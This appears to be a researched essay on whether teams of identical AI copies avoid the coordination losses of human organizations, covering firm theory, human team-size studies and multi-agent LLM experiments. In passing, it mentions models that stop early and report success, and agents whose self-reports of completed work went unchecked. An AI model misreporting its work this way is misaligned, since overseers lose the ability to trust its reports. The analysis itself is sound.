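Becker and Murphy also noticed that wide knowledge reduces the need for coordination. Economists and lawyers who study the same questions need to consult each other less if some of them hold both degrees. Joint degrees with medicine are rarer because a medical degree costs much more. Every AI copy is trained on all three subjects, so a job that used to need three experts and their meetings may need only one copy.

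Hierarchies can also exist to sort problems by difficulty. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano 2000), production workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists above them. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve what. It doesn't carry over to copies of one model, since a copy higher in the hierarchy has the same weights as the copy that is stuck, though it might have a more useful context.

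A company can build such a hierarchy from different models. For example, a small model might attempt 1,000 customer requests at 10 cents each and succeed on 800, while a large model would succeed on all of them at a dollar each. Sending everything to the large model would cost $1,000. Trying the small model first and passing its 200 failures to the large one would cost $300. The saving depends on the small model detecting its own failures, which is often the hard part.

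Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025) studied how AI affects knowledge hierarchies like Garicano's. According to Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* (2026), they found that basic AI shrinks firms and advanced AI enlarges them.

### Shirking

The losses in Williamson's theory could occur even if everyone wanted the firm to succeed. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered people who would rather someone else did the work. In the situation Border (2004) describes in *Moral hazard in teams*, each member chooses how hard to work, and the others can see only the team's total output.

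If ten partners share revenue equally and an extra day's work by any one of them brings in $1,000, the partner who does it earns only $100. If each values a day off at $300, nobody works the extra day, and each ends up $700 worse off than if all had. With two or three partners, each would work it, because a half or a third of $1,000 is more than $300. Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who can run a pay scheme that doesn't hand all the revenue back to the team, for example by withholding everyone's bonus when output falls short. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output, and that US survey data fit this.

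Copies will probably avoid most of this. They don't split the revenue or value a day off. A company can also record everything each copy writes, so it can see more than their joint output. But whether a model works hard depends on its training, and copying preserves the result. If a model tends to stop early and report success, its copies will have the same tendency.

### Teams that agree about everything

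The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, which they defined as groups whose members all want the same result but see different facts and must each act on what they see. They studied which decision rules serve a team best and how much it would gain by letting its members communicate.

A lot can go wrong even when agents don't disagree. In one example, a factory can fill one order a day, and two agents each deal with one customer, whose order is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $400. If both agents accept, the factory fills the larger order and pays the other customer $600 in compensation.

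When the agents can talk, they accept the better order and average $850 a day, because at least one of the two orders is large on three days out of four. When they can't, the best they can do is have one agent accept everything and the other decline everything, which averages $700, the same as one agent working alone. The second agent therefore adds $150 a day only if the two can talk, so talking is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

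Identical copies can do even worse. Two copies with the same weights and instructions tend to arrive at the same rule. The best shared rule is to accept only large orders, which averages $600, less than a single agent earns. Letting the copies toss coins doesn't raise that average. Adding one line to each copy's context to specify which copy takes the orders brings the average back to $700.

Marschak–Radner team theory fits copies better than Holmstrom's model. It leaves out conflicts over pay but keeps the problem that members hold different information, as copies with different contexts do. It still overstates what copies can do, for two reasons. First, it assumes that members follow the best rules available, which LLMs may not find, so it gives only an upper limit on what copies could achieve with given information. Second, it assumes that members share a goal. An agent told to protect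 the budget and an agent told to ship the product on Friday may work against each other even though they have identical weights.

### The case that copies escape human limits

The fullest arguments for copying workers predate today's LLMs and concern "ems". An em, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes training one em for a job and copying it a million times, which spreads the cost of training over all the copies.

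Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, saw much more to gain. A company could save an em's state regularly and pick the save from when it worked best. For every short task, it would start a fresh copy from that save and delete the copy afterwards. No worker would be tired or bored, which Shulman thought might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the company could save an em's state again once it had learned what the job required, and start further copies from there.

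LLM agents already work somewhat like this, since each new session starts from the same weights with an empty context. When ten translators each need to know the whole manual, one copy can read it and the software can start the other nine from a snapshot of that copy, which saves nine readings. The same method removes much of the training time in Brooks's law, because a newcomer can start with the context of a copy that already knows the project.

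Shulman also proposed a way to keep the copies' aims aligned. The owner would test one em exhaustively, copy it, and delete each copy before its experiences could change its values. Ems that accept deletion would form what he called a superorganism, a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could solve collective action problems without laws or contracts. It would resemble a family as Becker and Murphy describe it, in which affection makes people less inclined to shirk or to grab a larger share.

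Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies similar reasoning to AI in general. He thinks the larger change is that AIs can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved", which people miss when they picture one very clever assistant. Distilling a model means training another on its output, and merging copies means combining what they have separately learned. Patel therefore expects AI firms to grow and improve at unprecedented speed even if individual models are no cleverer than their human counterparts.

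### Where the argument meets resistance

Hanson agrees that ems would be copied in huge numbers but doubts that this would make them much better at working together. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", as the factory example also shows. Copies that take on different tasks adapt to them, and the adapted minds may be hard to merge again. A firm that avoids this problem by using short-lived copies of a single em gives up innovation, and the em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task. Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains cheaply. He concedes that copies trained for the same work would coordinate "a bit better" because they share values.

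Shulman's plan to delete copies before they drift doesn't address the point about adaptation, because whatever a copy has learned is lost unless it leaves a record. Today's agents face a mild version of the same choice. Their weights stay fixed, so they don't drift apart in skill, but what they learn about a project survives only in notes and files that other copies must read. Patel's hope depends on merging copies, and it is an open question whether that would work after they have spent a month on different parts of one project.

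In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that copies of one person would have even stronger reasons to help each other than members of a family clan do, and he expects future societies to be wary of them for that reason. Modern firms and governments give up the close cooperation of clans in return for flexibility and specialization, which he considers a huge net win. Copies that favour one another could work very well together but badly with everyone else in the organization.

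Becker and Murphy's remarks on insects are a reason to doubt that making workers alike removes every coordination problem. Honeybees don't bargain over wages, and their division of labour is genetic in origin, but it still changes with how hard it is for them to communicate where the food is.

How much copying helps depends on which cost is meant.

| Cost in a human organization | What shared weights do to it | What remains |
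|---|---|---|
| Hiring and general training | Remove it | Computing cost for every copy |
| Learning the particular project | Reduce it, if new copies start from a saved context | Someone has to read the material first, and it takes up room in every context |
| Shirking and bargaining over pay | Remove most of it, if training instilled the right aims | Conflicting instructions; any bad habit is in every copy |
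| Misunderstanding between specialists | Reduce it, since all copies have the same vocabulary and background | Facts known to one copy and not mentioned to another |
| Instructions distorted on the way down | Nothing; exact forwarding, which any software allows, removes most of it | Vague instructions stay vague |
| Detail lost in reports on the way up | Nothing | The orchestrator's limited context |
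| Steps that depend on earlier steps | Nothing | The whole critical path |
| Merging separate pieces of work | Reduce it slightly, through common style and habits | Conflicts between pieces that copies wrote without seeing each other's |
| Lack of variety | Add to it | Correlated errors, identical choices where different ones would help, fewer new ideas |

The theories don't establish how large the loss in each row is. Copies could be a very large improvement if shirking and office politics account for most of what large organizations lose, but the improvement will be modest if most of the loss comes from limited attention and dependencies, as Williamson's account would suggest.

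### One leader and many helpers

Fourie (2026) takes one row of the table, limited attention, and builds a model of a research laboratory on it. The leader has a fixed amount of judgment, C, and one unit of attention to divide among projects. Everything else, such as running experiments and writing code, is "execution", X, which people or AI can supply. If the leader divides attention in proportion to the size of each project, the laboratory's output is

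C¹⁻ᵝ Xᵝ, with β between 0 and 1.

When β is 0.6, twice as much execution gives 52% more output, ten times as much gives four times the output, and a thousand times as much gives 63 times. With a thousand times as much execution, output rises 16-fold if β is 0.4 and 251-fold if β is 0.8. Fourie assumes that β lies between those two values and doesn't estimate it, so the formula shows how returns diminish but leaves their rate very uncertain.

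The model forecasts how many people a laboratory employs. As AI takes over more of the tasks in each project, projects become cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of them and at first needs more people. If an AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs and β is 0.6, the number of people rises until AI does about 93% of the tasks and then falls. In a field where no task needs a human assistant, a laboratory ends up with one researcher directing machines.

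Fourie studied 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers and found that, up to December 2025, the number of authors per paper had not changed detectably with how much of a researcher's work AI could do. This is weak evidence either way, because only 20% of quantitative social scientists surveyed in early 2026 used coding agents regularly, and most of the growth in use dated from late December 2025.

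For a workforce made of copies, the most important assumption is that C stays fixed. An orchestrator's judgment, good or bad, can be copied, unlike a human leader's. If copies could supply good judgment as well as execution, a company could double both, and the formula would give twice the output. This would amount to opening a second laboratory, and output would fully double only if neither laboratory needed to know what the other was doing.

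## Measurements of human teams of different sizes

Theories of the firm explain why output per worker might fall as a team grows, but not by how much. Researchers have been measuring the loss for more than a century, first in people pulling ropes and later in programmers and scientists. They often summarize the result as an exponent. If output grows as the number of workers to the power of 0.8, doubling the team multiplies output by 1.74, and each worker produces 13% less. An exponent of 1 means output grows in proportion to the team, and an exponent above 1 means each person produces more in a larger team.

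### Lost effort and lost coordination

The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had people pull on a rope together and reported in 1913 that each person's performance fell as the group grew. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) says that he blamed mainly coordination, which gets harder in larger groups, but also thought that motivation might suffer. Psychologists later studied the loss of motivation under the name social loafing. Researchers have found in many settings and cultures that people tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility and nobody can tell who contributed what.

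An experimenter can separate lost effort from poor coordination by making people believe they are pulling with others when they are alone. Suppose someone pulls 60 kilograms alone, but only 50 when blindfolded and wrongly told that five others are pulling too. The missing ten kilograms must be lost effort, since there is nobody to coordinate with. If six people actually pulling together manage 240 kilograms, or 40 each, poor coordination accounts for the other ten kilograms lost per person. A team of AI copies should avoid most of the lost effort, but sharing the same weights doesn't ensure that they coordinate well.

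*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) had 47 online teams of one to 32 people do crisis mapping, turning reports about a disaster into a map of events. People in teams worked less hard than people on their own, partly because they picked easier and less productive subtasks. They also collaborated more as teams grew. If AI copies chose their own subtasks, they might all make the same choice, like the two copies taking factory orders, though not out of laziness.

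### Software projects in companies

Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO) predicts the labour a program needs from its length in thousands of lines of code. Labour rises as length to the power of 1.05 for small projects of a familiar kind, 1.12 for intermediate projects and 1.20 for projects under tight constraints. A program ten times as long therefore needs about 11, 13 or 16 times the labour, respectively.

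The later version, COCOMO II, calculates the exponent for each project. The *COCOMO Quick Reference* gives it as 0.91 plus a hundredth of the sum of five ratings: how familiar the work is, how flexible the requirements are, how well the designers have settled the architecture and its risks, how cohesive the team is, and how mature the organization's process is. The exponent is 1.23 for a project rated "very low" on all five and 0.97 for one rated "very high".

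Raising team cohesion alone from very low to very high lowers the exponent relating labour to program size by 0.044, which saves 18% of the labour on a program of 100,000 lines. If copies earn the top rating for cohesion, they save roughly that much compared with a badly divided human team, and less compared with a good one. Sharing weights doesn't affect how flexible the requirements are or settle the architecture.

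COCOMO's exponent relates labour to the length of the program, not the size of the team. One person writing a long program alone would probably slow down too, because it has more parts that can interfere with each other. Studies that directly compare teams of different sizes mostly find that larger teams are less productive per person. Scholtes and colleagues cite a study of 99 European Space Agency projects in which productivity fell significantly as teams grew, and one of more than 4,000 industrial projects in which doubling the team did not halve the time. However, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes an analysis of industry data that in most cases could not establish a gain or a loss from scale. Where it could, projects in Java and Visual Basic gained from scale and those in PL/I lost.

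### The dispute over open-source projects

Open-source projects let anyone read the code and propose changes, and keep a public record of every commit (a saved batch of changes with an author and a date). Two groups of researchers at ETH Zurich used these records and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the commits and active developers in each. Commits grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

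Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 of the most popular projects on GitHub, each with at least 50 developers. They measured weekly output by the number of characters changed, because commits vary widely in size and developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as a team member, because a developer who hasn't committed for longer than that has less than a 10% chance of returning. Output per team member was proportional to team size to the power of −0.86. Total output therefore grew as team size to the power of 0.14, so doubling the team increased total output by about 10%.

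Counting one-time contributors as team members for the full 295-day window can make a team look less productive even when nobody has slowed down. For example, if ten regulars each make ten commits a week and 90 other people each make one commit during the window, the team grows from 10 to 100 while weekly commits rise only from 100 to about 102, so output per member falls by about 90%. Scholtes and colleagues still found a decline when they repeated their analysis without one-time contributors, so those contributors can't be the whole explanation.

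The five-day window can also bias the result in the other direction. Suppose one developer makes one commit in a quiet week, while four developers make three each in the week before a release. Four times as many people have made 12 times as many commits, which gives an exponent of 1.8, but the deadline may have caused both increases.

Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that developers prompt each other to do more, for example when one person's change exposes a fault that another fixes. The other is that a few people contribute far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Output would then grow faster than the group even if people had no effect on each other. This second gain wouldn't carry over to copies of a model, because a larger group of copies is no more likely to include an exceptional contributor.

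Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied to Scholtes's group in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, arguing that the two studies had looked at different kinds of project. Their result held only up to about 30 to 50 simultaneously active developers, and 134 of their 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers in total. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by running each group's method on the other group's projects. They also removed one questionable step from each method. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

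| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without the significance filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of projects mattered much less than the method. Sornette's group had averaged only the 250-day periods in which the link between developers and output was statistically significant, which discards periods with a slope near zero. Scholtes's group had included the start of each project, when a developer often uploads a large amount of code written earlier. The record shows this as a burst of output by a tiny team, so later output looks like a decline.

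With both steps removed and all the projects pooled, the two methods still differ by 49 percentage points in how often they find increasing returns, down from 99. Gut and Goldman didn't test whether window lengths explain the remaining difference. To forecast the output of AI copies with either exponent, a forecaster would first have to decide whether a copy that is idle this week counts as part of the team.

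A later study, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), avoids some of these problems. It sampled 201 GitHub projects so that every team size from 2 to 1,711 had fair coverage, removed the largest and smallest commits, and measured both team size and output over 42-week windows. It used eight measures of output, from commits to the complexity of the code. On every measure, output per member was 13% to 21% lower with each doubling of team size, so a team ten times as large produced about 4.6 to 6.3 times as much.

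Gote and colleagues prefer a larger estimate, a drop of 22% to 30%, which controls for how many colleagues' code each developer edits and what share of their edits are to other people's code. But developers who write more will naturally edit more colleagues' code, so the first control is partly a result of high output and may distort the estimate. Team size alone explained no more than 11% of the variation in output per member, so it predicts very little.

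Small teams may be an exception to the decline in output per person. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019), a study of more than 2 million GitHub and Wikipedia users, found that output per person rose with group size in small groups and levelled off in larger ones. Gote and colleagues found that one of their eight measures peaked at 7 members and another at 19, but both peaks disappeared once they took the pattern of collaboration into account.

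### Large and small teams in science

Studies of scientific teams measure the kind of work a team produces as well as the amount. Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), the preprint of a paper they published in 2019. Larger teams' work had slightly more impact, but it became less disruptive with each added member.

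The measure behind this finding, the disruption index, is based on what later papers cite. Let a be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

D is close to 1 if later papers cite a paper but not its predecessors, and close to −1 if they always cite the paper and its predecessors together. If a is 6, b is 2 and c is 12, D is 0.2.

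The critics' objection follows from the formula. A longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite one of the references, which moves some of those papers from a to b and adds others to c. If the longer list changed the counts to 4, 4 and 24, the same paper would score 0. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) reports that larger teams cite more references, and that the link between team size and disruption in about 60 million publications turns positive once reference counts are equal across team sizes.

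Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) dispute this in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replying that larger teams still develop existing ideas more often after controlling for the length of the reference list. They argue, partly from Nobel Prize cases, that an alternative index critics used to reach the opposite result misclassifies development as disruption. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to have its effect.

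Researchers dispute even the direction of the effect, so it would be unwise to predict from these data that a thousand copies on one research project will produce only incremental work. Wu, Wang and Evans also accept that topic, design and resources account for part of the difference. If small teams do have an advantage, a laboratory could easily divide a thousand copies into 300 small teams. That would help if the advantage comes from having few colleagues to consult or persuade, but it would help less if the advantage comes from different people having different ideas, since all 300 teams would have the same weights.

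### What copies would inherit

The productivity loss most likely to carry over to copies comes from working on what somebody else has made. In regressions by Gote and colleagues, teams whose share of edits to other people's code is ten percentage points higher write about a fifth fewer lines per member, other things being equal. Copies probably find each other's style familiar, but a copy that starts with an empty context has to read even its own earlier code as if a stranger had written it, so this loss could be larger for copies than for people. Merging causes a similar loss, because when two copies change the same function at the same time, one of them has to resolve the conflict.

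Other losses in these data come from how people join and leave projects. In most of the projects that Scholtes and colleagues studied, one-time contributors made more than 40% of the commits. A founder who works every evening and a user who fixes one typing error each count as one developer. AI copies don't have other jobs, and the last copy to join is as able and as committed as the first. Saved contexts also remove much of the time that Brooks said new team members need for training.

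Records of past projects can't show how much of the measured decline each of these causes accounts for, because researchers didn't assign the team sizes. Successful projects attract contributors and also have older and larger programs, in which every change takes more care. Output per member would then fall as the team grew even if coordination took no effort. Managers may also give the hardest jobs to the largest teams. If volunteers join projects that are already moving fast, the bias can run the other way.

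Mao and colleagues avoided these confusions by holding the job fixed and varying only the size of the team. Such experiments are expensive with people, who also learn from their first attempt and can't repeat the job as if it were new. With AI agents, a researcher can give the same task to one copy and to thirty-two, then delete their contexts and run it again.

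## Experiments that vary the number of agents and the structure of the task

Three research groups have run experiments in which teams of different sizes do the same jobs, usually with every agent on a team running the same model. One group timed the teams, another scored their answers, and the third only counted their tokens.

### Twenty functions, one to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of Amdahl's law, which says that the fraction of a job that must be done serially limits how much a team can speed it up. Each job consisted of 20 short Python functions that together made up a maths library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics. The researchers wrote tests for every function in advance. Teams had one to five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2,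 and each combination ran five times.

The researchers varied how many of a job's 20 functions depended on each other. In the parallel version, 18 were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each function used the one before it, as a variance function uses a mean function. In the serial version, 16 formed such a chain.

| Version | Longest chain | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Limit from the critical path |
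|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 of 20 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Serial | 16 of 20 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column assumes that all functions take equally long to write. Its values are higher than Amdahl's limit, the researchers' benchmark, because one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote everything else. A team that matches Amdahl's limit here could still have been faster.

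In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the agents started and gave each chain to a single agent. Parallel jobs typically ran 2.19 times as fast as with one agent, mixed jobs gained less, and serial jobs gained almost nothing. Amdahl's law predicts this order. On the parallel jobs, teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of Amdahl's limit, while Claude teams did not. Part of the loss came from waiting, because each round of work lasted until its slowest agent finished.

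In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and messaged each other about their choices. The median speedup across all runs was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when the program assigned the work. The typical self-organized team therefore took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. Self-organized teams also failed more tests along the way, with a median of 19 failures compared with 4 for teams whose work was assigned.

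The cause is visible in the logs: agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote functions a teammate had finished, and started on functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first function in the opening round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to use three. This is the factory problem from team theory, in which identical copies make identical decisions when they need different ones. A list of who does what fixed most of these problems.

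Choosing their own work did reduce the time agents spent waiting, because fast agents could pick up unfinished functions. The average agent waited 1.42 seconds per round for the slowest one, compared with 2.64 seconds when assignments were fixed.

### What idle agents cost

On serial jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. The software in this experiment required a reply from every agent in every round, so even idle agents, which should need almost no tokens, kept using them. Agents with no work left sent encouragement, such as "Great job Dev1 on completing task-10!" In one mixed job, 45% of a team's replies achieved nothing. A blocked Claude agent sent the same status report 13 rounds in a row.

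Much of that sixfold increase is probably avoidable, since a program could call an agent only when there is work for it. The self-organized teams' token use rose with team size but their speed did not, which is a harder problem to fix.

Several features of the experiment favor the teams. The dependencies were known from the start and dividing the work took no time or tokens, whereas an orchestrator would have spent both on these steps. Agents reported their own functions as complete, and the software didn't check that the tests passed. The researchers also repeated runs that timed out, up to twice, and dropped those that still failed. All 91 of these retries were for self-organized teams, so the figure of 0.88 probably makes those teams look better than they were.

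Delays from waiting and exchanging messages matter less when each job is larger. A model can write a function that adds up a list in seconds, so a few seconds of delay is a large share of the total time. If each job took an hour, the same delay would hardly matter.

### Splitting a budget or adding to it

Mieczkowski and colleagues use an added-budget design, in which each new agent brings its own computing budget, so total token use grows with the team. In a matched-budget design, the total stays the same and a larger team has to share it. The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agents.

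Suppose that one agent solves 40% of a set of problems when allowed ten steps and 65% when allowed 40, while four agents with ten steps each solve 60%. An added-budget study would compare the team with the ten-step agent and correctly report a gain of 20 percentage points. A matched-budget study would compare the team with the 40-step agent and correctly report a loss of five points.

A company deciding how to spend a fixed sum needs the matched comparison. The added-budget comparison matters more to a company with idle chips, or one whose single agent lacks the time or context to take more steps. It also applies to forecasts of millions of AI workers, because they assume that computing power grows with the number of copies.

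Splitting a token budget among several agents leaves less for the work because each agent has to learn the project first, which *SquidAgent* (2026) calls re-exploration cost. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and understanding the project takes 20,000. One agent has 80,000 left for the work. Four agents get 25,000 each and have 5,000 each left, or 20,000 in total. Starting all four from a saved context would recover much of the difference.

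The *SquidAgent* software runs subtasks in parallel only if it expects that to use fewer tokens than running them in turn. The parallel estimate includes the slowest worker, repeated exploration and the work of reconciling the results. Its designers wanted to compare finishing times, which users notice, but could not predict them reliably enough.

Larger token budgets often improve results. In *Assembling the CREW* (2026), one to five agents running the same model wrote the related-work sections of research papers. Quality generally rose with the number of agents, and so did total token use. The agents had different roles, such as searching, criticizing and writing, so the fifth agent added a new kind of work as well as more work. The experiment did not test a single agent with as many tokens as the five agents used.

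Some studies give teams and single agents equal amounts of one resource but not another. *AutoScientists* (2026) gives teams of agents and a single-agent system the same computing power for running machine-learning experiments, but the teams use more tokens on reasoning and discussion. That comparison is sensible for a laboratory whose scarce resource is chips for experiments. The paper also reports that two graphics processors made each experiment 1.52 times as fast, and four made it 2.18 times as fast, because the time the model spends reasoning doesn't shrink. Under Amdahl's law, those figures imply that roughly 30% of the running time on one processor can't be shortened by adding more, which would keep the speedup below about 3.5 times however many processors were used.

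### Five ways to organize agents

The largest matched-budget study is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. A later version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The first version of the preprint had 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and Google's blog post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), still gives those figures. The current preprint has 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and several of its conclusions are weaker than in the first version.

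A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The nine models, which ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each worked alone and in four kinds of team.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent takes up to ten steps | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and software joins their answers together | 37.0% | 11.4 |
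| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who also message each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results differed greatly between tasks. The next table shows the best of the four kinds of team on each benchmark.

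| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |

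The study's largest gain was on financial analysis, where the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. Its worst result was for independent teams on PlanCraft, where the score fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative decrease of 70.0%. The small gains in the table are weak evidence of a real improvement, because the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck.

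Judging by logs from the two benchmarks with the most extreme results, the difference appears to depend on whether the task has enough separate work for several agents. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents. The lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. On a finance question, a single agent searched the news and company filings one after another and covered neither well. A team could have one agent read the news, one read the filings and one study the company's operations, then combine their findings.

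### Whether the budgets really matched

Kim and colleagues write that every arrangement had the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per task on average. If so, the experiment tests how to split a fixed token budget and can't show what a company would gain by tripling its computing power.

The other reported figures are inconsistent with equal budgets. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. According to the appendix, a single agent could take at most ten steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 in total.

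If the teams did have larger token budgets, the extra tokens may explain part of their gain on financial analysis. The PlanCraft result would then be even worse for teams, since they lost despite having more tokens. The finding that a badly chosen team can do much worse than one agent is therefore more reliable than the size of any gain.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known claim is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. The formula has a positive term for the effect of adding agents and a negative term that reduces that effect as the single agent's score rises. The two terms cancel out at about 45%.

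Neither term is well established. The first has a p-value of 0.487, so chance alone would often produce an effect that large. Across the 95% confidence interval for this term, the crossing point ranges from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to nearly 0.7 above it. The second term has a p-value of 0.105 when the calculation allows for the tendency of results on the same benchmark to resemble each other, up from 0.004 in the ordinary calculation.

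The researchers call this saturation effect their most robust result. But the effect that survives their corrections is mainly that of the single agent's score by itself, and it is positive. This shows that teams do better on tasks that are easier for one agent, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that the teams' advantage disappears.

It is still plausible that teams help less when a single agent already does well, since an agent that is right 90% of the time leaves little to improve while the coordination overhead remains. But the benchmark results fit a precise threshold only loosely. Teams gained slightly on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and centralized teams did 19% worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. Single agents scored nearly the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the results for teams were very different,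 so the structure of the task matters more than the single-agent score.

The full formula also predicts less well than its reputation suggests. Its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in success it accounts for in configurations it wasn't fitted to, is 0.373, down from the 0.513 reported in the first version. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how teams coordinate add almost no predictive power.

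### Errors that grow 17-fold

Another widely quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Google's post describes this as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. Based on average success rates, independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralized teams about equally often. The amplification figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53% of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often.

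The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are instead estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which the researchers derived from the tokens in the agents' logs. It is unclear what could have grown 17-fold in independent teams, since they took only 58% more turns than a single agent and did not coordinate. This measurement has no detectable effect on success once the formula includes the others.

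Independent teams did badly, but their design explains much of that. The software combined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing could catch a mistake. The result is a good reason to have something check the agents' work, but it doesn't show that agents working separately do worse when a reliable test can pick out the correct answer.

### Larger teams and newer models

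Most of the teams in this study had three or four agents. In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues ran teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams did best with fewer than seven, and teams with an orchestrator gained little beyond five.

The paper's claim of a hard ceiling beyond three or four agents relies on a curve in which the number of turns grows as roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, reaching 157 turns for a team of ten. The researchers fitted the curve to the averages of five arrangements, none of which had more than four agents by the paper's count. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three debating agents took 26.1, so the curve mixes up the effect of team size with the effect of how much the agents talk.

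The researchers also tested their formula on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using only the web-research benchmark.

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

The formula predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, but they did not do best with any of them. The blog post cites the formula's 87% success rate at picking the best arrangement as a reason for developers to stop guessing, but that figure comes from configurations much like the ones used to build the formula.

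Each model's best team scored between 48% and 50%, while single agents scored between 34% and 45%. The models that did worst alone gained most from teamwork, as the saturation idea predicts. GPT-5.2 gained three percentage points, which could easily be chance on a benchmark of 100 questions. If each new model is better alone, teams may gain less on this kind of test, but the same models will be able to attempt harder tasks, where a single agent again scores low.

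A further check compared teams of identical copies with teams that mixed stronger and weaker models. The mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than copies of the stronger model when they had an orchestrator, but two points higher in debates. These results show no obvious disadvantage to using identical copies, but they are a poor test of whether variety helps, because the mixed teams included weaker models.

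### Tokens per agent

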